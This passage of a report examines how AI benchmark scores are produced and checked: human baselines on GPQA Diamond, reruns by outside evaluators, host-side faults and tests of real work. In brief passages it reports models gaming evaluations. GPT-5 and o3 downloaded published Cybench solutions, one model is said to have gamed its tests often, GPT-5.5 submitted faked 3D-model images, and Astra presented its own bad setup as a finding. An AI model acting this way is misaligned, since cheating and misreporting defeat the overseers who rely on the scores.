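| Just under 70% | PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | Diamond only |

The first three are from the 2023 GPQA paper. The last is from a chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement, though some web pages attribute it to the GPQA paper. The choice matters for o1, whose score of 77.3% was ahead of OpenAI's recruits but would have been behind the specialists' 81%.

The 81% is a poor basis for comparison, because those specialists' answers helped decide which questions went into Diamond. A question qualified only if at least one of its two specialists got it right, so their score on the selected questions had to be at least 50%, regardless of their ability. A score of 81% means that both were right on about 62% of the questions and one was right on the rest.

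To see how large this bias can be, suppose specialists have a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a collection and a 40% chance for each question in the other half. Their average is 65%. Suppose we then keep only the questions that two specialists both answered correctly. Those two score 100% on the selected set, while new specialists with the same ability would score about 82%. The new specialists do better than 65% because the filter removed many of the hard questions, but the first pair's extra 18 points are due to luck.

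OpenAI avoided this problem by testing new people. Its figure is the best of the four to compare with a model's Diamond score, and it is lower than 81%, as you would expect from the selection effect. But in its announcement, OpenAI didn't say how many people it recruited, how long they had, whether they could use the web, or whether each person answered only questions in their own field.

We can't tell how much of o1's lead was due to chance without knowing the number of recruits. The lead was 7 to 8 percentage points, or about 15 questions. If one recruit answered each question, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 points, and the lead would be only 1.7 standard errors. If several recruits answered each question, the human average would be more precise. This doubt doesn't apply to the leading models of 2026, which score about 95% and are ahead by some 50 questions, though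 the questions have been public for years.

The average also doesn't show how scores differed by subject. o1 did much better on the physics questions than on the chemistry and biology questions, where its combined score of about 65% was below the recruits' overall average. OpenAI did not report human scores by subject, so o1 may have scored higher than the physicists but lower than the chemists.

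"PhD level" can also suggest one very learned person, but the specialists who checked GPQA's questions did so in their own fields. Suppose a chemist gets 70% of the chemistry questions right and 34% of the rest, which is what GPQA's skilled outsiders scored. Chemistry makes up 47% of the questions, so the chemist would score about 51% overall. A model that scored 70% would match a panel of specialists and be well ahead of any typical member, so in this respect "PhD level" understates the model's ability.

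### What a fair human comparison needs

A human baseline is a score from people that a model's score can be compared with. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 of these baselines, found shortcomings in how researchers had collected and reported them, and provided a checklist for doing both better.

A claim that a model beats a given share of a group must rest on scores from enough members of that group. If a model beats 18 of 20 randomly chosen members, it is at the 90th percentile of that sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the share it would beat in the whole group runs from about 70% to 97%. That range is too wide to support a claim about the top 10%. If the members are volunteers, they may also be better at a difficult test than their colleagues.

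Human scores also depend on motivation, since low effort lowers them and makes the model look better. Olympiad contestants have trained for years and want a medal, but a specialist paid a flat fee per question earns more per hour by guessing early. Researchers who measure a human baseline should therefore pay for correct answers or at least report what they paid.

When a model is said to beat people, the time, tools and attempts each side had should match what the claim implies. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with olympiad contestants on three tasks, and the model had an advantage on only one. The paper warns that this isn't a head-to-head comparison. GPT-5.5 worked at medium effort and wrote one program per task, while the contestants had five hours for the three tasks and up to 50 submissions for each. The result is weak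 evidence that people are still ahead, and the tests that allow repeated attempts or let the model check its work give very different results.

Conditions can't be identical in every way, because a model can write hundreds of programs at once. Limiting both the model and the person to five hours equalizes the time but not the amount of work done or its cost. A useful report includes the model's time, amount of work and cost, so that readers who care about cost can judge the result differently from those who only want to know what is possible.

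The people and the model should answer the same questions and be marked the same way, including on questions they skip. If each specialist answers only 20 of the 198 Diamond questions, the evaluator should assign them at random within that person's field, because people who choose their own questions will avoid the hard ones. The evaluator should also publish the human answers to each question, so that outsiders can repeat the comparison without faulty questions and see whether the model's lead comes from one subject.

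## Rerunning the test and comparing the results

An outsider can check a published score by running the test again. This is cheap for GPQA Diamond. At the price and reply length that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5, one run through the 198 questions costs about $25, and 16 runs cost about $400. It is harder to explain why a new score differs from the published one, because problems with the rerun itself can cause the difference.

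### How to run the test again

The evaluator first has to choose the exact model to test and the company that will run it. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, the obvious choice is the vendor's own service. The choice is harder for open models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and many companies host them. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the biggest source of variation in results.

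An evaluator with enough hardware can run a downloadable model itself instead of relying on a hosting company. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version to customers. To check its setup, CAISI reran GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and reproduced Z.ai's published results. This is a good habit for any evaluator, because a failure to reproduce a known score may reveal a mistake before it affects the other tests.

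The next step is to copy the vendor's settings. For ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Z.ai's model card for a later model, *GLM-5.3*, lists the scaffold and its version (Claude Code 2.1.207), maximum reasoning effort, a temperature of 1.0, up to 128,000 new tokens and at most 300 rounds of interaction. But Epoch AI notes that evaluators often leave out the prompt and temperature, so outsiders can't trace a discrepancy to its source. If the vendor doesn't state the reasoning effort, the safest course is to test both the default and the highest level and publish both scores.

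Prompts can affect even a recent model's scores. On three mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks GLM-5.2 for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

The token limit has to leave room for the longest replies. DeepSeek V4 used 32,670 tokens per question in Vals AI's run, so a limit of 32,000 would cut off many of its answers. The time limit has to allow for the slowest replies too. DeepSeek V4 took 15 minutes per question on average, longer than the 10-minute default timeout in Epoch AI's experiments.

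Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. The vendor used the same 198 questions, so its score and Epoch's can differ by chance only because the model's answers vary from run to run. Extra runs reduce the effect of this variation.

The evaluator must also separate failed calls from wrong answers. Suppose a model would get 170 of the 198 questions right, but a host cuts off its replies to 20 hard ones, ten of which it would have got right. If the evaluator counts the 20 as wrong, the score is 160 out of 198, or 80.8%. Leaving them out gives 160 out of 178, or 89.9%, because the remaining questions are easier. To get the correct 85.9%, the evaluator has to ask the 20 questions again with a higher limit on reply length. But if a reply repeats itself until it fills a generous limit, the model has failed and the answer should count as wrong.

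Someone should then read the replies. A model that scores 85% gives about 30 wrong answers per run, few enough to read them all. Vals AI's published search pattern accepts "answer is (C)" but not "answer is C", so a right answer in the wrong format would score nothing. In Vals AI's ranking, Laguna M.1 used 17,660 tokens per question and scored 27%, barely better than guessing, while Laguna XS.2 scored 55%. Vals AI gives no reason for the low score, and an evaluator who sees one like it should read the replies before concluding that the model is bad at science.

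A model can also get a correct answer by looking it up. When CAISI read the records of models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found that GPT-5 had used a command-line program to download a published solution, then submitted the answer from it. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3.

The evaluator should publish the score with its standard error, the number of runs and failed calls, the host, the date and all the settings. Epoch AI also publishes the prompt, reply and mark for each question, so a vendor that disputes the score can point to the questions on which the two runs differ.

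### Faults on the host's side

Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies and kept everything else the same. To save money, it averaged four runs instead of the usual 8 to 32. Every model's score varied with the host, some more than others.

Some hosts refused requests because they had received too many. Epoch AI retried each refused question up to three times and counted it as wrong if the retries failed, which lowered these hosts' scores substantially. It did this to show how hosts complicate testing. It almost always resolves such errors before reporting a score on its public results pages. An evaluator who forgot to do so would publish a low score because the model had never received some of the questions.

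Other hosts returned empty or unfinished replies before the model had reached its token limit, or enforced a lower limit than they advertised. The most misleading fault occurred when Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The reasoning setting didn't arrive correctly, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who had tested only the high setting would have got a plausible score and wrongly labelled it as high effort. Comparing the number of tokens the model uses at two effort levels would expose this.

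Hosts were noticeably worse at running the newer GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3. Bugs in a new model's hosting tend to disappear over time, but evaluators want to publish soon after launch, so the first outside scores for an open model are among the least reliable. OpenRouter paid for the requests Epoch AI sent through its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control, and its list of faults includes several on OpenRouter.

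The interface, the format in which a program exchanges messages with a model, can also change the score. Many evaluators use an older OpenAI format because nearly every host accepts it. OpenAI reports that its newer format raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, a Chinese vendor, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the older format on tau-bench, a customer service test.

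MiniMax measured the 23-point loss itself, and the figure may not apply to other models. But they could plausibly lose some points on a test with many turns, because some interfaces don't pass a model's earlier thinking back to it at the next turn. CAISI lists "preserving internal reasoning" among the settings it copied from Z.ai. This problem can't arise on GPQA Diamond, where the model replies only once.

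### Epoch AI's check of eight vendors

The best-known systematic rerun is Epoch AI's comparison of published GPQA Diamond scores with its own. For each vendor, it took the best-performing model that it had tested itself:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
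| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column, z, is the difference divided by the standard error. For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or about 0.55. If only chance separated the two scores, a gap at least this large would occur about 59% of the time. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and no model's z is close to either threshold.

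This test would catch only a large exaggeration. OpenAI could have published 88.5%, eight more right answers than Epoch AI found, and still passed. Pooling the results for all eight models gives a more sensitive test. The published scores are higher for six of the eight models, and the average difference over all eight is 0.7 points. The standard error is just under 1 point, so the true average difference could easily be zero, or 2 points. The six-to-two split could also easily be chance, since eight coin tosses split at least that unevenly 29% of the time.

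Only the published score for Mistral's model came from a third party. Leaving it out raises the average difference to 1.1 points, which is still about one standard error.

Epoch AI's method may also be too lenient. Its standard errors include chance variation from the choice of questions, but it used the same 198 questions as the vendors, so that variation can't explain a difference in scores. If Epoch AI ran GPT-5 16 times, its figures imply that the score of a single run varies by only about 1.4 points. A gap of 1.2 points would be unremarkable if OpenAI had run the test once. If OpenAI had also averaged 16 runs, the gap would be about 2.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, though a slightly different prompt could still explain it.

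Other evaluators' results make deliberate inflation look less likely. Vals AI measured 85.6% for GPT-5 and CAISI measured 86.9%. With Epoch AI's 84.5%, these scores average 85.7%, which matches the score OpenAI published. Vals AI also tested Opus 4.1, Maverick and Grok 4. Across these three models and GPT-5, the vendors' scores are on average 1.6 points higher than Epoch AI's and 0.4 points lower than Vals AI's. On average, Epoch AI's and Vals AI's scores differ more from each other than either set differs from the vendors' scores.

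Claude Opus 4.1 is the least certain case, because Epoch AI's table doesn't show whether thinking was on. Both figures in the table lie between Vals AI's scores of 76.3% with thinking on and 70.0% with it off.

Agreement between two evaluators' scores on GPQA Diamond is only weak evidence that their scores would agree on other tests. The test has short questions, a fixed answer key and no tools, so evaluators have few chances to run it differently. Epoch AI also tested only one model per vendor. If the models had memorised some answers, that would have raised their scores in the rerun too.

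### A five-point gap across many tests

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), by Sam Donahue, a fellow in a research programme on AI safety, made a wider comparison, matching 194 published scores with outside results for the same model and test. The vendors' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap didn't differ significantly between Chinese and American vendors.

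An average difference of 5 points over 194 pairs is too large to be chance, but it could come from different settings. If one pair in five compared a model with thinking on to the same model with thinking off, and turning thinking off lowered the score by 20 points, those pairs alone would add 4 points to the average. The project used AI models to match names across three databases and to judge whether test conditions were comparable when the records didn't make this clear. Its own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias in how the project chose among variants of a model.

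The gap between a vendor's score and an outside score can depend heavily on who reran the test. SPAR's *How We Built This* compares the vendor's 83.7% for MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond with 83.5% from Artificial Analysis, a gap of 0.2 points. Vals AI lists the same model at 59.3%, which would have made the gap 24.4 points. The page also describes the 0.2-point gap as typical of the project's average, but that average is 25 times as large.

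The 5 points are a fair estimate of how far to expect an outside score to fall below a vendor's when nobody has matched the settings carefully, but they don't measure dishonesty.

### Who reruns the tests

Epoch AI is the easiest evaluator to check, because it publishes its code and records. But of the 59 benchmarks in its combined index, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists only 13 as internal evaluations, counting old and new versions of FrontierMath separately. The scores for the rest come from outside leaderboards. Epoch AI has also taken money from OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath.

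Artificial Analysis and Vals AI test many models under the same rules and publish costs and speeds alongside scores, which makes them useful for comparing rival models. Artificial Analysis also runs private tests, which outsiders can't rerun to check the results. One of these, AA-Briefcase, consists of long office tasks that end in spreadsheets or presentations.

Both evaluators drop tests that have become too easy for newer models. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from its main index in one revision, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Vendors had often cited all three. Once an evaluator drops a test, there is one fewer outside check on the scores vendors later publish for it.

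The ARC Prize Foundation tests models only on its own puzzles, some of which it keeps from the public. METR, a research nonprofit, studies AI agents and looks closely at how they reach their results. According to LayerLens' *The Score on the Box*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol gamed its tests more often than any other model it had evaluated. The same article gives Sol 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line test. METR's finding is a reason to read the records behind that score, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from gaming.

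Governments have access that other evaluators lack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI has tested versions of American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities. Its scores for those models, especially on hacking, may therefore be higher than the public could get.

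Neither institute sells models, but CAISI has a national interest in the outcome. It has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include evaluating "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". That interest is a reason to look at the individual scores when CAISI ranks Chinese models below American ones.

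*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside organisations run every benchmark a vendor reports at launch. These organisations should not depend on any single funder or give AI companies seats on their boards. The launch announcement would then include independent scores. At present, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly publish their results after a model's release, and people cite the vendor's figures more often than theirs.

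Faster results also tend to cover less. CAISI published a broad assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, a month after the model's release on 16 June. The two governments' joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out a week after the model. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran only a selection of hacking tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model, and based its overall rating on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

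### Chinese models in CAISI's tests

In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond but rated the model lower overall than DeepSeek had. DeepSeek's results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Test | Access to the questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
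|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad-style science) | Public | 74% | 72% |
| Three mathematics tests, averaged | Public | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% |

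DeepSeek V4 Pro is about as good as Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics questions and far behind on the two tests whose questions aren't public. We would expect this if DeepSeek had trained heavily on the kinds of questions in public tests. But the model also trails on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, although CAISI estimated that score from only some of the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro may instead be weaker at long tasks that require tools. PortBench is both private and a long task, so its result fits either explanation. Testing the model on public and private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles of equal difficulty would be more informative.

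CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones DeepSeek would fail. Its comparison chart is less neutral, because it includes only those of CAISI's own tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro lags. In the full results, DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of nine tests. The eight-month estimate also weights five subject areas equally, so ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. Someone choosing a model for science and mathematics questions could reasonably prefer DeepSeek.

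In the GLM-5.2 report too, reproducing Z.ai's science score didn't confirm the company's claim about programming. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, close to Opus 4.8's 90.9%, but at 41.7% on PortBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. That 19-point gap is about three standard errors.

CAISI's scores on long tasks also depend on its set-up. It warns that its SWE-bench Verified results tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. Vals AI later gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% on that test, 22 points higher than CAISI's score. DeepSeek may have updated the model in between, since Vals AI's science ranking includes a version labelled "0813". CAISI's 44.6% for the older DeepSeek R1-0528 is about halfway between the scores DeepSeek and Epoch AI got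 with different scaffolds.

Outside evaluators can disagree about open models even on GPQA Diamond. CAISI measured 83.8% for Kimi K2 Thinking, while Vals AI measured 78.5%. For GLM-5.2, Vals AI's score is 85.6%, almost 6 points below CAISI's. A reader who saw only Vals AI's figure might wrongly suspect Z.ai, the model's developer, of inflating its score. CAISI ran the model itself with the recommended settings and confirmed Z.ai's result, so CAISI's figure is the better guide to what the model can do.

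A model's score can differ between two reports from the same institute. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint British and American report, published six days later, gave it 24%, and neither report explains the difference.

Outsiders also test abilities for which vendors publish no scores. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 without hacking scores. CAISI found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, as did UK AISI on its short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, UK AISI found it level with the older Opus 4.5.

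### What a disagreement suggests

The table lists common patterns in rerun results, with the first explanation to consider for each and a check that could confirm it. A pattern can have more than one cause.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The scores differ by less than about two standard errors | Chance, or a small difference in settings | Average more runs and compare the answers question by question |
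| The outside score is 10 to 25 points lower, and the replies are short and fast | Thinking was off or at a low level | Rerun at the vendor's effort level and compare token counts |
| An open model's score changes with the host | Failed calls, cut-off replies or a faulty installation | Count the errors, then use the vendor's service or your own servers |
| The score and token count are the same at every effort level | The setting isn't reaching the model | Send the request directly to the host, without a service in between |
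| The score is close to guessing although the replies are long | The program can't find the answers, or the replies end too early | Read the wrong answers |
| The science score matches but a long coding task comes out much lower | A different scaffold, interface or token budget | Rerun with the vendor's scaffold and interface |
| Several outsiders agree with one another but not with the vendor | A different model version, or extra attempts, as may have happened with o3 on FrontierMath | Ask the vendor for the exact version and the record of its run |
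| The outside score is much higher than the vendor's | An updated model, a better scaffold or answers found online | Check the version, then read the records with web access blocked |
| Public scores match, but the model trails its rivals on private tests | Training aimed at public tests, or a real weakness at the private tasks | Write new questions in the style of the public test |

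## What a correct score says about a model's ability to do real work

A correct score may be a poor guide to what a model can do at work, even if outsiders have reproduced it, the vendor has disclosed its settings, and nobody has found signs of leaked questions. GPT-6 Astra answers about 96% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but it succeeds on about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems freelance work that professionals have already completed. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out two months later, succeeds on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

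### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks by separating the intended ability from the task and the scoring rule. For the school arithmetic test GSM8K, the ability is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is answering word problems, and the rule is an exact match with the answer key. A high score is direct evidence only of performance on the task, and concluding that the model has the ability requires a further argument.

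GPQA covers one part of a scientist's work, recalling and applying difficult knowledge, and leaves out most of the rest. A GPQA Diamond question states the whole problem in a short text and offers four options, one of which is right. Someone else has already decided that the question is worth asking and has an answer. A research chemist has no answer key and has to choose the question, find out what others have tried, plan an experiment and notice when a result makes no sense.

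Codeforces is closer to real work in one respect, because the model has to write a program that runs. But the problem statement specifies exactly what the program must do, the site's hidden tests show clearly whether it does, and nobody has to maintain the solution after the contest. A professional programmer often gets a vague request and has to change a large program that other people wrote and will go on using.

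A score's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. A Codeforces rating is very good evidence that a model can do well in programming contests, since the test is almost the same activity, but much weaker evidence that the model could take over a programmer's job.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many benchmark papers don't argue that a correct score shows an ability to do real work. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with an AI model. From those, a team of 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

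| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 53.4% is a high estimate, because the reviewers gave credit even where the builders only suggested that their design captured what users want. Nearly half of the definitions also covered things people disagree about, such as "harmlessness".

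Bean and colleagues also warn about tests that borrow questions from human exams. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers people can handle on paper. A model that does well on them may still fail when the numbers are larger.

The counts are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out later tests that vendors built, such as OpenAI's GDPval.

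### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much paid remote work AI can do from start to finish. It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had done the work for clients (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects include product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work a professional delivered. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours.

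People compare the AI's files with the professional's and give the AI's work one of three marks: the lowest if a reasonable client would reject it, the middle one if it is as good as the professional's, and the highest if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that get one of the top two marks. A design that meets most of the brief but has a flaw the client wouldn't accept counts as a failure, the same as if the AI had delivered nothing.

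Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because the best system at the launch in October 2025 passed only 2.5% of the projects, and two judges who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. Borderline cases matter more now that the leading models pass a fifth or more.

The projects also aren't a random sample of remote work, because the builders left out jobs that involve dealing with other people, jobs whose results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which judges can't easily assess in a web browser. So a score of 41.3% doesn't mean a model could do 41.3% of all remote work. It also doesn't measure the share of the projects' total dollar value, because the rate counts a $200 logo and a $10,000 animation equally.

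An update in July 2026 shows how much the test conditions can affect a score. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元. Some of the rise since 2025 came from the scaffold, the software around the models. The Center for AI Safety had improved it by adding a second agent that acted as a demanding client and returned faulty work for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

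The same update tested whether AI judges could replace the human ones. The AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, though they ranked the models roughly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover the fakery only by opening the 3D model itself.

Anthropic published the November figures and sells the top-scoring model, Fable 5.2. Its table gives about 21% for both Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 leads them by about 20 points, nearly five standard errors on a test of this size, so chance can't explain the lead. But a reader should find out who ran each model, who judged the files and how much each model could spend before concluding that Fable 5.2 is twice as good at this work. A Claude lead is plausible, because the Center for AI Safety, which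 doesn't sell models, also found one in its July results.

### Tasks from one office

Stewart reports that Epoch AI tried models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It graded the results against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every submission if it had come from an employee.

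The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow but produced a cluttered chart.

Long tasks are hard partly because a model has so many chances to go wrong. If a project has 40 requirements and a model meets each one 96% of the time, it meets all 40 in only about 20% of projects, assuming that its errors are independent and it never goes back to fix one. A model can therefore be right nearly every time on short questions and still fail most long projects. These percentages are close to Astra's two scores only by coincidence.

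*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two newest leading models and four others in November, and none met the standard for an employee. This result is partly due to the choice of tasks. Epoch AI had already dropped the task of making a basic chart, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. If an evaluator removes each task as models master it, models will always fail the remaining ones, however useful they become.

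### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

A project's maintainers might still reject a bug fix that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They read each change before deciding whether to merge it into the shared code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

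They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. Opinions about code vary, and standards change. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. These gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their solutions to about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

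The 68% acceptance rate for human fixes is uncertain because it comes from only 47 reviews. If the true rate were only 55%, which is about as low as the sample allows, the gap would still be roughly 16 points. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but rejected others for breaking unrelated code or not fixing the bug.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in one way, because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be different for models from late 2026.

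Automatic tests can also reject good fixes, partly because, as OpenAI points out, the people who wrote the tests could settle the details of a fix in conversation. METR found this fault in only one of the 27 tasks it checked for it, while OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found it in 49 tasks, about 10% of the benchmark. The two findings are compatible, since a sample of 27 is too small to rule out a rate of 10%. A score from automatic tests can therefore be too high or too low, but in METR's sample the tests wrongly passed far more fixes than they wrongly rejected.

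The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0 to test whether a change is good enough for a maintainer to merge into a real open-source project. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable ran at "Xhigh" effort and Carbon at "Medium", which may explain part of the gap between those two. The best models score above 95% on SWE-bench Verified, but its tasks are different, so only part of the drop to 49% can come from FrontierCode's stricter standard. METR's study isolates that effect better because METR marked the same changes by both standards.

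Cost also matters at work, and a table that gives only the best score doesn't show it. At "High" effort, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task. Claude Opus 5.5 got nearly the same score at "Max" for $12.82 per task, although its tokens cost half as much as Fable's. At "Max", Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at "Xhigh".

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many people use a model for advice and do the work themselves, so the result also depends on them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models from mid-2025. Leading models had already scored higher than experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment had failed. But access to the models made no significant difference to whether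 the novices completed a core set of tasks.

A model's benchmark scores could all be correct and still not predict how much it helps a novice, for several plausible reasons. A benchmark question contains the relevant facts, while a novice may not notice which detail matters or know what to ask. The novice also has to recognise bad advice, and some steps require hands-on practice.

The researchers registered their analysis before they saw which group had done better, which makes the result more trustworthy. But 153 people is a small sample for detecting moderate help, so the models may still have been useful. If 4 of 76 people succeeded without AI and 8 of 77 succeeded with it, the success rate would nearly double, but a difference that large could easily be chance. The models tested are also more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the models of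 late 2026.

### Scores that rise together

One reason to take benchmarks seriously is that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists check whether scores on a test correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

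When tests agree, combining their scores removes much of what is specific to each test. Suppose scores on each of ten tests have a correlation of 0.8 with an ability that all ten share, and the rest of each score is specific to that test. The average of the ten scores then has a correlation of about 0.97 with the shared ability, so it should predict a model's result on a new test of the same kind better than any single score.

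The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more careful version of this average. Epoch AI can't simply average the percentages, because most models have taken only some of the tests and the tests differ in difficulty. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

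A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores at once. Two models' values of C can be compared even if the models took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

For example, suppose two models have capabilities of 162 and 166, and a is 0.1. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 140, the formula predicts scores of 90% and 93%. On one with a difficulty of 165, it predicts 43% and 52%. The harder benchmark separates the models better, while a saturated one like GPQA Diamond adds little information about the leading models.

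A single overall score also doesn't show where a model is strong. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scores 167 and Astra 164, while Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for programming would pick the wrong one.

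The index also changes when Epoch AI adds results. Lee lists Fable 5.1 at 164, but Stewart lists it at 166. That difference is as large as Astra's lead in Lee's comparison.

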